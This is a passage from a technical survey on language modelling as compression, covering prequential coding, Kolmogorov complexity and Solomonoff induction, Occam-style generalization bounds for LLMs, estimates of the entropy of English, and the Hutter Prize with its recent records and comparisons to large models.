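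Blier and Ollivier then used a prequential code. The sender transmits a first batch of labels without a model, and both sides train the same network on them, starting from the same random numbers. The sender uses the network's predictions to encode the next batch, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats. The whole set of labels took 45,300 bits, 27% of the plain version, and the final network classified 93% of new photographs correctly. The early batches took more bits than the plain version, and the running total fell below it only after 5,000 photographs. For a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, the code took 2% of the plain version. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the code length with a graph. If you plot the bits needed for each new label against the number of labels so far, the area under the curve is the length of the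 whole file, and the area above the level where the curve settles is the part due to the model.

A language model that goes through its corpus once does almost the same thing. Training computes the loss on each batch of text before that batch changes the parameters, so the sum of these losses is the length of a file that encodes the corpus. Somebody with the file and the training script could recover the corpus by repeating the training run and decoding each batch in turn. Delétang and colleagues note that the total length is then the losses plus the size of the script, but the encoder and decoder must both do all the training, which would be too expensive for a large model. Even here, the lossless copy of the corpus is the file, not the parameters.

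Counting the bits needed to describe the model also shows when a network has only memorized. A large enough network can learn random labels perfectly, so a file that leaves out the network's description would be almost empty. But Blier and Ollivier prove that random labels don't compress. For any code, the chance of saving more than 11 bits on the whole set is less than one in a thousand, so any bits missing from the file must be in the description of the network. The same reasoning applies to a language model that recites a long random password from its training data. If the password's bits aren't in the prompt, they must be in the parameters.

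### What the theorem leaves open

For ordinary text, which isn't random, the length of the file tells you very little about what is in the parameters. The theorem holds for any predictor, including a table of letter and space frequencies in English. With arithmetic coding, that table needs about 4.1 bits per character, compared with 4.75 for a code that treats all 27 symbols alike. Llama 2 7B compresses Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its original size, or about 0.7 bits per character. The proof is the same for both predictors, so the theorem can't explain what Llama 2 can do.

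The compressed file doesn't depend on how the model arrived at its probabilities. Suppose two models predict a page of sums, and one has memorized those sums while the other can add. If they assign the same probabilities throughout, they produce identical files. On a page of sums that nobody has ever printed, the model that can add would produce a shorter file, but the length measures only how well it predicted. You'd need another test to find out why it predicted better.

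Another limitation is that the theorem is about total code length. Suppose a model encodes a 1,000-token biography at 2.7 bits per token, or 2,700 bits in total, most of which encode the choice of words. A model that predicts the subject's birthday with certainty saves only 8.5 bits, or 0.3% of the file, compared with one that assigns equal probability to every day of the year. This difference barely changes the log-loss, but it would matter much more to a reader who asks for the birthday.

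People who take compression seriously as an account of intelligence can accept all of this and reply that the interesting fact is how low the loss goes. Kraft's inequality supports them, since a model can't get a low loss by giving every text a high probability. It has to take probability away from texts that don't occur. A model that needs one bit less per token than another gives a real passage of 100 tokens about $10^{30}$ times the probability, and no theorem guarantees that a network will achieve this. Differences in loss also seem to matter in practice. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks and found a correlation of about −0.95, in each area tested, between a model's average score and the bits per character it needed on recently collected text.

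I think this reply is right about loss, but it does little to justify the word "compression". Because of the theorem, "compresses this text better" and "has a lower loss on this text" mean the same thing, so the correlation would be just as strong if the paper never mentioned compression.

The vocabulary of compression is useful only where it leads to something the loss alone doesn't, and the clearest case is the size of the model. Delétang and colleagues found that for any given amount of text there is a best model size, beyond which extra parameters add more bits than they save. Log-loss by itself has no such turning point. Llama 2 7B takes up 14 gigabytes, so it would have to compress about 60 gigabytes of text like Wikipedia before it beat gzip. But this penalty comes from using a two-part code, which counts the model's parameters as part of the compressed data. A prequential code doesn't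 count them, and the only extra bits come from the model's worse predictions while it is still learning.

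## Theory linking short descriptions to generalization

A model that predicts its training text well may still predict new text badly, because it may only have memorized what it saw. Several theorems limit how much worse it can do on new text when its description is short compared with the amount of data it fits. These theorems are the main reason to expect that compression could explain generalization, or good performance on data outside the training corpus.

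### The shortest program

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently came up with the idea of Kolmogorov complexity, the length $K(x)$ of the shortest program that prints $x$. The first million digits of pi look random, but a short program can calculate them, so their complexity is low. Most long strings have no short program that prints them, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings.

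The length depends on the programming language, but any general-purpose language can run programs written in another if you add an interpreter. The two lengths therefore differ by at most the size of the interpreter, whatever $x$ is. This difference hardly matters for a corpus of several terabytes, but it can be decisive for a single text, since somebody could design a language in which a one-bit program prints the whole Bible.

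No program can calculate $K$ for every string. If one existed, you could use it in a loop that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. The loop and the calculator together might take a million bits, so a million-bit program would print a string that no program under a billion bits can print, which is a contradiction. You can show that $K(x)$ is at most some number by producing a program of that length that prints $x$, but no general method can rule out a shorter one.

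### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff's predictor, published in 1964, considers every program that could be producing the sequence seen so far. A program $p$ of length $|p|$ gets weight $2^{-|p|}$, and the probability of a sequence that begins with $x$ is the total weight of the programs that print such a sequence:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x\ldots} 2^{-|p|}.$$

No program is the beginning of another, so by Kraft's inequality the weights add up to at most 1. To predict the next symbol, you drop the programs whose output has not matched the data so far, then compare the total weights of the remaining programs that predict each possible symbol.

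Suppose a 1,000-bit program produces the sequence. Its output always matches the data, so it stays in the sum, and $M(x)$ can't fall below $2^{-1000}$ however long $x$ gets. The total log-loss over the whole sequence, $-\log_2 M(x)$, is therefore at most 1,000 bits. The predictor loses at least one bit each time it gives the true next symbol a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, even over a trillion symbols. For a random source, the same argument shows that the total loss exceeds that of a predictor with the true probabilities by at most the length of a program that calculates those probabilities.

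Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote *Language Modeling Is Compression*, extended this from prediction to action in 2000. His ideal agent, AIXI, receives observations and rewards from an environment it can act on. It considers every program that could be the environment, drops those that contradict its history, and weights each remaining program $p$ by $2^{-|p|}$. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose well later. The guarantee for prediction doesn't carry over, because an agent's actions affect what evidence it gets. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for some choices of programming language, AIXI can act badly forever, since it may never try the actions that would correct its beliefs.

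Rissanen's minimum description length principle is a version of the same idea that people can calculate. It favours the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to state the model and encode the data with it. For example, a table that predicts English characters from their overall frequencies, with 27 symbols including the space, has 26 free numbers. A table that also uses the previous character has 702, and by Shannon's 1951 estimates it saves about 0.7 bits per character. By a rule of thumb for simple models, stating each free number takes $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 N$ bits for $N$ characters. On 1,000 characters, the larger table saves 700 bits but takes about 3,400 extra bits to state, so the principle favours the smaller one. On 100,000 characters, the larger table saves 70,000 bits and takes about 5,600 extra bits to state, so the principle favours it.

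### How a short description limits the error

Let a model's error be a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of next tokens it guesses wrong. Its true error is the average over new examples from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, applies to a model chosen before seeing the data. On $n$ independent examples, the chance that the model's training error is lower than its true error by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

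A trained model is different, because training picks it from many candidates after seeing the data, and one of the candidates may have been lucky. If the description has $L$ bits, there are $2^L$ candidates. The chance that any of them was that lucky is at most $2^L e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

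With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error exceeds the training error by at most this amount. People call this an Occam bound, after the principle that simpler explanations are better. The code that assigns descriptions to models must be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, you could give a one-bit description to whichever model came out of training, and the bound would no longer hold.

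With a billion examples and $\delta = 0.01$, a model with a million-bit description has a gap of at most 0.02. The raw weights of a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits each total 112 billion bits, for which the formula gives an upper bound of about 6. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is "vacuous", meaning it gives no useful limit on the gap.

The guarantee depends almost entirely on the ratio of $L$ to $n$. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, the description must be shorter than about 0.03 bits per example. Apertus 8B has 0.0085 bits of storage per training token, so if every token were an independent example, even its uncompressed weights would guarantee a gap of at most about 0.05. But tokens in the same document depend on one another, and counting whole documents as the examples makes $n$ much smaller.

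Testing a model on 10,000 fresh examples is enough to estimate its error rate to within 0.015 with high probability, whatever the model's size. An Occam bound isn't needed for that, but it is interesting because it would help explain why the model does well.

### Bounds for real language models

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first generalization bounds for language models that beat random guessing. They used Solomonoff's weights, replacing a model's Kolmogorov complexity with its compressed size. Log-loss has no maximum, so they capped it by mixing each prediction with a small, equal probability for every token. They counted each document as one example, so the model's description had to be very short for the bound to beat guessing. They therefore trained GPT-2 so that its 124 million parameters were determined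 almost entirely by choices made in advance, with training adjusting only a small set of numbers.

The bound was 12.12 bits per token for this restricted model and 70.76 for GPT-2 trained normally, while guessing evenly among all tokens takes 15.62. On unseen text, the restricted model needed 10.53 bits per token and often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The normal model needed 4.35. Lotfi and colleagues proved that a bad model generalizes slightly, though they call their results mathematical proof that large language models generalize. They also beat guessing with models trained on text whose tokens they had shuffled.

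Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated tokens rather than documents as data points. They used a relative of Hoeffding's inequality that allows each item to depend on the ones before it. Because 1.2 trillion tokens is a large number relative to the length of the model's description, they could use ordinary Llama 2 models that other researchers had compressed to 2 bits per parameter.

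| Model | Bound on log-loss (bits per token) | Bound on wrong next-token guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Even guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

These models write good text, so the guarantee applies to something people use. But it covers only new continuations of contexts from the sampled training text, not contexts the text didn't include. The guarantee also gets worse as the models get larger, even though larger models fit the text better. Ten times as many parameters make the penalty about three times as big, and the improvement in loss is too small to make up for it. Because the bound ranks the models in the wrong order, it can't explain why the larger ones are better.

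*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with much shorter descriptions of models. A prequential code keeps growing after the model has stopped learning, because it must specify the exact wording of every new page. In requential coding, sender and receiver start with identical copies of an untrained "student" model, and the sender also has a "teacher" trained on real text. At each step the student generates a numbered list of candidate batches of text, using random numbers that both sides share. The sender picks a batch by a rule that makes the picks follow the teacher's distribution, and transmits only its number. Both sides train their students on that batch and repeat. The number takes roughly as many bits as the extra bits needed to code the teacher's text with the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's own, and this shrinks towards zero as the student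 comes to match the teacher.

The descriptions came to about 1 bit per parameter for models whose size and training data grew in the proportion that makes the best use of computing power. The bounds tighten as such models grow, and they are better than 4-bit weights would give even if rounding to 4 bits did no damage. Strictly, the guarantee applies to the student, which imitates the teacher closely but isn't identical to it. Qiu and colleagues also found that among models with the same loss, larger ones have much shorter descriptions. If this holds up, the parameter count is a poor measure of how much a model has stored.

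The same reasoning works for other kinds of description. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the bits in the weights with a count of the concepts a model uses out of a fixed pool, and adds penalties for whatever the concepts miss. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the bound to AI agents that do machine learning research. An agent that repeatedly checks its ideas against the same validation data can fit that data by luck, so it has to describe its strategy in a short message, from which a second agent builds a model. A message of 100 tokens at 17 bits each has 1,700 bits, so with 50,000 validation examples the second model's gap is at most about 0.11. If the second model does as well as the first agent's model, the first agent's success probably wasn't luck.

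### Sutskever's joint compression

All these bounds concern new examples of the same task. In his August 2023 talk *An Observation on Generalization*, at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, Ilya Sutskever addressed the harder question of why training on raw text helps with tasks that nobody trained the model to do.

He proposed thinking of the raw data $X$ and the data for the task $Y$ as two files. A good compressor that gets both at once should never do much worse than if it compressed them separately:

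$$|C(X,Y)| \le |C(X)| + |C(Y)| + \text{a constant}.$$

The bits a compressor saves by compressing two datasets together instead of separately measure the structure they share. Suppose $X$ is a huge English corpus and $Y$ is English in a cipher that replaces each letter with another. The key is one of 26! possible replacements, so stating it takes about 88 bits. A joint compressor can state the key and then compress $Y$ as ordinary English, while a compressor that has only $Y$ must learn English again from the enciphered text. To get the saving, the joint compressor has to find the key, which lets it decipher $Y$ without having seen any enciphered text paired with its plain version.

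The best possible compressor here is the shortest program that prints both files. No neural network can beat it by more than the length of the network's own description, because a program could contain the network. Sutskever argued that training a large network approximates the search for that program in practice. The network's layers can carry out many different computations, gradient descent searches through these computations by adjusting the weights, and a larger network can come closer to the ideal. On this view, adding up the log-loss over one very large mixed dataset is already joint compression, so no special method is needed. As evidence, he used an OpenAI model that predicted images pixel by pixel. The better it predicted pixels, the more useful its internal features were for recognizing what the images showed.

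The inequalities are sound, but the argument only shows that an ideal compressor would achieve the saving. A real network may be so far from ideal that it misses the shared structure entirely. A shorter code also doesn't guarantee that the shared structure is easy to use, and Sutskever acknowledged that his theory doesn't explain why simple classifiers can extract useful features from these networks.

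### What a compressor with limited room would keep

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, get more definite predictions by asking what an ideal compressor of limited size would store. They use a function that Kolmogorov introduced in the 1970s. For data $X$ and a size limit $s$, it gives the lowest loss that any model with a description of at most $s$ bits can reach:

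$$h_X(s) = \min_{M:\,K(M)\le s} \left(-\log_2 P_M(X)\right).$$

A very small model does best by storing grammar, since every sentence uses it. With more room, it can add common facts, then rarer ones. Past a certain size, only noise is left to store, such as which of several equally good wordings an author chose.

To calculate how quickly this happens, Pan and colleagues invented a source of text in which each sentence combines a fact with a grammatical pattern. Facts turn up the way customers choose tables in an imaginary restaurant. A new customer usually joins a table with a probability that rises with the number of people already there, and sometimes starts a new one. So a few facts become very common, most stay rare, and new ones never stop appearing. After $N$ sentences, the best predictor's excess loss per sentence is at most of the order of

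$$\frac{d_{\text{facts}}}{N^{1-a}} + \frac{d_{\text{grammar}}}{N},$$

ignoring logarithms. The two $d$'s measure how complicated the facts and the grammar are, and $a$, between 0 and 1, says how often new facts appear. The grammar term vanishes quickly and the facts term slowly, so the model learns to write properly long before it knows much.

If a model has room for only $C$ bits and the fact ranked $i$ in popularity has a frequency proportional to $i^{-1/a}$, the lowest possible excess loss falls as $C^{-(1/a-1)}$. This is a power law like those that developers observe when they make models larger. To reach this minimum, each bit must go where it reduces average loss the most, so facts below a certain frequency get no bits, even if the model has seen them many times.

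Pan and colleagues tested this by training small models on made-up biographies. A model with 7.2 million parameters always failed on facts that occurred fewer than 508 times, no matter how many times it went through the data. They estimated that the exponent $1/a$ is between 1.35 and 1.5 for real web text. According to the theory, doubling a model's capacity would then remove between 22% and 29% of its excess loss. Small models also failed on the obscure questions in PopQA, a quiz dataset, although Pan and colleagues had to use the answer's popularity as a proxy for its frequency in the training text.

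The power law for the loss comes from the power law assumed for the frequencies of the facts, so it isn't really a discovery about compression. When all facts were equally common, the loss stayed flat, dropped suddenly, and went flat again. The cutoff is the more interesting prediction because it identifies which facts a model will lose. However, the theorem describes an ideal compressor that knows the true distribution and uses every bit perfectly. Trained networks show a similar cutoff in experiments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

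### Training below the entropy

A model whose training loss is lower than the entropy of the source must have memorized some noise. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, claim that this always harms generalization. By their theorem, if the training loss is 0.3 bits below the entropy, the test loss on an equally large set must be at least 0.3 bits above it. They explain that a dataset has a minimum compressed size, so any bits a model saves on one half must be added to the other.

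This leaves out the bits needed to describe the model. Suppose there are a billion training documents with 2,700 bits of entropy each, and a model gives 99% of its probability to the true distribution of documents and spreads the other 1% evenly over the training documents. Each training document then takes at most 37 bits to encode, while a new one takes about 0.015 bits more than it would under the true distribution. The training loss is far below the entropy, and the test loss is almost equal to it. The missing bits are in the model, because its description has to include the whole training set. So the theorem doesn't hold for a model trained on a finite dataset.

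Their experiment is more convincing. They trained a 75-million-parameter model repeatedly on about 50 million tokens, which normally makes a model overfit badly. They pushed the loss on each token towards an estimate of that token's entropy instead of towards zero. The best loss on unseen text fell from 3.515 to 3.364 in natural-log units, and to 3.280 with dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network. The estimates came from another model that generalized well, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge.

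A short description is enough for a model to generalize, but it isn't necessary, which limits every Occam bound. The imaginary model with the 37-bit documents has an enormous description and still predicts new text almost perfectly.

### Does training find short descriptions?

Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, but this does little harm to the bounds because they need only an upper limit on it. The choice of programming language is a bigger problem. For a neural network, the architecture acts as the programming language, and Lotfi and colleagues measure a model's complexity with the architecture already given. The bounds hold for any language fixed in advance, but they are tight only if the patterns in English happen to have short descriptions in that language. No theorem explains why transformers, the networks behind modern language models, should suit English.

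The more serious objection is that gradient descent lowers the log-loss rather than minimizing program length, and the weights take up the same space on disk whatever their values. Networks trained in the usual way can also learn random labels, which are incompressible. Measurements are therefore needed to show whether trained language models have short descriptions.

The measurements so far are encouraging, including the short codes of Qiu and colleagues. Lotfi and colleagues trained small models on number sequences generated by simple formulas, and others on random sequences of the same numbers, then stored the weights with less and less precision. The models lost the ability to recall the random sequences much sooner, as you'd expect if patterns take up less room than memorized facts. The 2023 evidence that larger models get better bounds was weak, because the bound only fell from 12.12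 bits for 124 million parameters to 12.01 for 849 million, with ups and downs in between.

Even if training favours short descriptions, it may not produce the model you want. A model can predict a word either from what its weights store or from the text in front of it. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) prove that a longer context never increases the minimum amount of information the weights must hold to reach a given error. They also trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of books, changing only the context length. At every model size, scores on multiple-choice questions without reference material rose until the context reached about 2,048 tokens and then fell. The proof shows only that the weights could store less. The loss on other texts also got worse beyond about 8,192 tokens, so something other than economical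 storage may be part of the cause.

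## Compression contests and measurements, from the Hutter Prize to large language models

No theorem gives the entropy of English, which limits how far English text can be compressed, so it has to be measured. Claude Shannon estimated it in 1951 by having people guess text letter by letter. Later measurements used programs, first in the Hutter Prize, a contest meant to encourage artificial intelligence, and then in tests of language models that weren't built for compression.

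### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon gave a subject the beginning of a passage and asked them to guess the next character, which could be any of 26 letters or a space. The subject guessed until correct, then moved on to the next character. Shannon recorded only the number of guesses each character took. These numbers contain the same information as the passage, because someone who always guessed in the same order as the subject could use them to recover it.

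The guess counts don't determine the entropy, though. Suppose a subject gets 80% of characters on the first guess, 10% on the second, and 5% each on the third and fourth. If those were the subject's probabilities at every character, the entropy would be 1.02 bits per character. But perhaps the subject was certain about 70% of the characters, split evenly between two characters for 10%, and split evenly among four for 20%. The guess counts would be the same, but the entropy would be only 0.5 bits per character.

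Shannon could only give a range for the entropy of English, 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character according to *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006). In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King had subjects bet on the next character, since bets reveal how sure people are, and concluded that the entropy was at most 1.3 bits. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who writes compression programs, thinks their figure is too high because people overrate unlikely outcomes. He simulated Shannon's guessing game with models whose probabilities he knew and estimated about 1 bit, plus roughly a quarter of a bit for capitals and punctuation.

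A language model's log-loss also gives an upper bound on the entropy, without having to infer probabilities from guesses. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran Llama 3.3 70B on 925 Reddit stories and measured a loss of 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's estimate. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) gives 0.77 bits per character for English prose from Project Gutenberg, using a table of which characters follow which earlier strings instead of a language model. But the table comes from the text being measured, so the estimate may be too low.

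Most of this work is on English. Zhong and colleagues note that other researchers have found similar values across languages. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) publishes anonymized data from its own experiment.

English may not have a single entropy. Shannon thought that predictions stopped improving much after about 100 characters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* reports a test of this with four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On web pages and Wikipedia, the bits needed per character were still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters of context, partly because a growing share of the tokens became almost certain. Poems needed more bits per character, and the number seemed to level off. A direct count of character pairs in the web pages, without a model, also showed faint statistical links between characters thousands of positions apart.

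If the decline never stopped, the entropy per character of an endless text would be zero, a possibility Wolfgang Hilberg raised in a 1990 paper. Nobody knows whether the decline stops, so nobody can say how close the best compressors are to the limit of compression.

### Why a perfect compressor would pass the Turing test

Mahoney starts from the idea that anyone who speaks a language has an implicit sense of how probable each string of words is. "Recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound almost alike, but an English speaker knows which one to expect. Imagine a machine that can calculate the exact probability $P(s)$ that a person would produce any string $s$. When the judge in a Turing test asks a question $q$, the machine can calculate how likely a person would be to give each answer $a$:

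$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{P(qa)}{P(q)},$$

where $qa$ is the question followed by the answer. If the machine picks its answers with these probabilities, they will vary just as a person's would, and the judge can't tell the difference. Real people don't all share the same probabilities, but this only helps the machine, because the judge has to allow for some variation.

People are good at language but bad at compressing files. Mahoney explains that compression also requires the sender and receiver to use exactly the same probabilities, while a person's probabilities differ from everyone else's and change over time. A computer can repeat a calculation exactly, so compressing text is only slightly harder for it than predicting text.

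The argument works for a perfect model, but a contest ranks imperfect ones, and the argument doesn't imply that a file 1% smaller brings a program 1% closer to conversation. It also requires the probabilities of conversations, while Mahoney's benchmark file is an encyclopedia. He didn't claim to know that the benchmark would lead to AI. In 2006 he still considered it an open question whether a program could learn a language model from raw text alone, though he pointed out that a blind person can learn the colour of the sky by being told. Base models have since mostly shown that this is possible.

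### The Hutter Prize

Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, launched the Hutter Prize in August 2006 and runs it with Mahoney and James Bowery. He writes in *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* that "intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers". The first contest file was 100 million bytes of English Wikipedia. In February 2020 the file became enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia made on 3 March 2006, and the prize fund rose from €50,000 to €500,000.

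Mahoney chose a gigabyte partly because he estimated that a person who spends several hours a day reading, writing, talking or listening processes about that much language in a lifetime. Another reason was that, at 1 bit per character, a gigabyte of text compresses to a billion bits, the amount of memory Turing predicted a machine would need to pass his test.

Entrants submit a compression program and the archive it produces, and the archive must reproduce enwik9 exactly when it runs with no input. If $S$ is the combined size of the two and $L$ is the previous record, then

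$$\text{award} = \text{€}500{,}000 \times \frac{L-S}{L}.$$

The improvement must be at least 1%, so the smallest award is €5,000. Each program may use up to 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk space, but no graphics processor or outside data. The time limit in hours is 70,000 divided by the computer's score on a standard speed test, or about 49 hours for one core of the contest's laptop.

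The program counts towards the total because otherwise an entrant could hide the whole file in the decompressor and submit an empty archive. This rule makes large pretrained networks useless in the contest. Hutter explains in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers* that an entrant can still use a network with a prequential code, where the network learns from the file as it goes, so its weights don't have to be sent. He notes that large transformers have set records for code length this way, but they run too slowly to qualify.

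The Hutter Prize requires lossless compression, even though people remember the gist of a text and forget its wording. Hutter gives nine reasons for this rule, some of them overlapping. Wikipedia is fairly clean, so there isn't much noise to encode, and all contestants have to encode the same noise. It's also hard to say in advance what counts as noise. For example, people with different keyboard layouts confuse y and z in different ways, so a typo may be related to the subject of an article, and a compressor that uses the connection will save space. Finally, you can turn any lossy compressor into a lossless one by adding a list of corrections.

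Mahoney adds that a lossy contest would need human judges, and he expects a lossy method to save little on text. If there are 1,000 ways to phrase an idea, a compressor that can ignore the phrasing saves only about 10 bits per sentence, which is about a tenth of the 100 or so bits that a 100-character sentence takes. The 1,000 is only an illustration, however, and a long sentence may have far more equivalents.

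Hutter argues that saving the last few bits takes understanding. He removes twelve words from a passage about HTML and asks what a reader could fill in. Pattern matching is enough to guess "HTML" and "XML" before "documents". Filling in "characters" as what the sequences in a text are made of takes knowledge of English, and completing "SGML, HTML and XML" takes some expertise. The example is fair, but it doesn't show what share of a real compressor's savings comes from each kind of guess.

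### Three records in a month

The record stood at 110,793,128 bytes from September 2024 until the summer of 2026, when three entries beat it within a month. On 26 June, *cmix-lex*, by Ibrahim Marcouch and Kaido Orav, reached 109,671,639 bytes. David Freelan's *cmix-obias* reached 108,521,870 on 19 July, and five days later Vladimir Ivanov's *fx2-cmix-T* set the current record of 100,424,672. The first two improvements were barely above the 1% minimum. Ivanov's was 7.5%, worth €37,300, and cut about 8.1 million bytes, roughly as much as the six earlier winning entries for this file combined.

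Most of the winning programs build on earlier winners. They use context mixing, in which many small predictors each work from a different part of the preceding text, and a mixer learns how much weight to give each one. Bowery (2024), in *Kaido Orav's fx-cmix Wins 6911€ Hutter Prize Award!*, points out that the winners have been predicting the next token since 2006, long before this became popular. The 2024 winner, *fx2-cmix*, added some language processing and put the articles in a better order. For *cmix-obias*, Freelan made the code 76% faster and used the time saved to run a larger network for mixing the predictions. He also added a pretrained correction network whose weights take up 23,002 bytes.

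Mahoney also ranks compressors on the same file with no prize money and no limits on time or memory. On 25 March 2026, nncp led this ranking, the *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, with 107,261,318 bytes, followed by cmix with 108,244,767. Nncp, by Fabrice Bellard, is a transformer that learns the file while compressing it. An earlier version had 56 million parameters, which at 2 bytes each would take up 112 million bytes, more than the whole entry. The method only works because the compressed file doesn't have to include them. Nncp took almost three days to compress the file, and cmix took about a week. The July prize record is 6% smaller than nncp's total, despite the contest's limits.

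That record equals 0.80 bits per character. In 2006, Mahoney wrote that no program had reached 1 bit, his estimate for people. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because enwik9 is full of easily predicted formatting codes that Shannon's subjects never had to guess.

The winning archive only has to print a particular billion bytes of Wikipedia, and the rules allow the decompressor to fail on every other input. You could turn a winner's predictor into a text generator, as you can with gzip, but at best it would continue encyclopedia articles. A base model also needs post-training before it can chat, so this alone doesn't refute Hutter. The more serious problem is that a better article order or faster code can also win, by reducing the file size without adding any knowledge that would help in a conversation.

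*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, calls the contest sound in theory but irrelevant in practice, because it excludes the large models that have driven progress in AI. The contest counts a model's size against it, so a model that is a terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits per byte must compress 800 terabytes of text to make up the difference. The essay concedes that this rule is very good at preventing cheating, but says the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years, apart from supplying researchers with convenient test files.

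### Language models without the size limit

Delétang and colleagues measured compression both with and without counting the size of the model. Their largest model, DeepMind's Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, compressed enwik9 to 8.3% of its original size. With the weights included, the total was about 140 times the original size (14,008.3%).

| Program | Compressed enwik9 (million bytes) | With program or weights |
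|---|---|---|
| gzip | 323 | 323 |
| *fx2-cmix*, 2024 prize winner | part of the total | 111 |
| nncp | 107 | 107 |
| *fx2-cmix-T*, 2026 prize winner | part of the total | 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | 89 | 14,089 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 83 | 140,083 |

Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes of weights save only 17 million bytes on this file compared with a program that fits the contest's rules. The comparison is unfair to Chinchilla in one way, because the tests cut the file into pieces of 2,048 bytes and the model started each piece with no memory of the others, while the contest programs can learn from the whole file as they go. Gzip compressed the same pieces only to 48.1% of their original size.

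The comparison is also unfair in the other direction. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so it had probably seen much of enwik9 before, and part of the 8.3% may be memory. Its results on images and sound are harder to explain that way. Delétang and colleagues took small greyscale patches from photographs and short stretches of recorded speech, and gave them to the model as if they were text. In the March 2024 version of the paper, the abstract and the results table disagree about how well this worked:

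| Data | Chinchilla 70B, abstract | Chinchilla 70B, table | Specialized compressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 43.4% | 48.0% | PNG, 58.5% |
| Speech | 16.4% | 21.0% | FLAC, 30.3% |

Chinchilla compresses best on either set of figures. It had almost certainly seen no images or sound in training, so it must have picked up the patterns from the data it was compressing, and its compression rate improved as each sequence got longer. Three small transformers trained only on Wikipedia expanded both images and speech, and even Chinchilla expanded random bytes to 100.8% of their original size. Its results on images don't show that it learned anything about the objects in the photographs, since LZMA2, the method 7-Zip uses, also has no built-in knowledge of images and compressed them to 57.9%.

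### Smaller models and unseen text

Much smaller models can also compress text well. A compressor from 2026 combines SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, with simple predictors that adjust to the file as they go. It compressed the first 100 million bytes of the Wikipedia file to 11.74% of their original size, beating two other compressors built on language models, the better of which uses a model 60 times larger. SmolLM2-135M still takes up about 500 megabytes, five times as much as the text, so the compressor wouldn't win the Hutter Prize either.

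To check whether the result came from memorization, the model's developers compressed a document published after the training data ended. It came to 0.72 bits per byte, compared with 0.94 for Wikipedia. The model can therefore predict text it has never seen, but one document can't show how much memorization contributed to the Wikipedia figure, because some documents are easier to predict than others.

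*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes a more thorough version of this check. Entrants would submit a model, and the organizers would later score it on Wikipedia edits made after the deadline. The model could not have memorized those edits, so the organizers would not need to count its size. Entrants could also use the reigning champion's predictions, and would earn credit only for improving on them.

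### Ten bits from a larger model

Lossy compression of text may save more than Mahoney expected. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed answers written by language models. When they generated several answers and kept the one that compressed best, it shrank to 6% to 7% of the original size. Asking the model for a short rewrite first reduced this to between 3% and 4%. Some of that saving comes from leaving out content, so it overstates how much of a text is just wording.

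Another experiment resembles a game of Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, attempts a problem and then asks up to ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 answers them, and Haiku revises its solution after each reply. A receiver who runs the same copy of Haiku can reproduce the questions, so the sender transmits only the answers, at one bit each. Opus's full written solutions would take thousands of bits.

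When Opus answered Haiku's questions about problems that Opus could solve and Haiku at first could not, Haiku reached the right answer in 7% to 72% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Averaged over the eight benchmarks, its recovery rate was about 32% with Opus's answers and 30% when it answered its own questions. Opus's answers helped on the geometry problems (37% against 28%), but on AIME, a mathematics competition, Haiku did better alone. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from Haiku reconsidering its work, which takes computation but no bits from Opus.

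Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and ten bits can distinguish 1,024 numbers, so Opus could have sent its answers to these problems directly. That would have recovered every AIME problem in the group, compared with 7% for the questions.

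## Tests of whether compression and the training objective predict behavior

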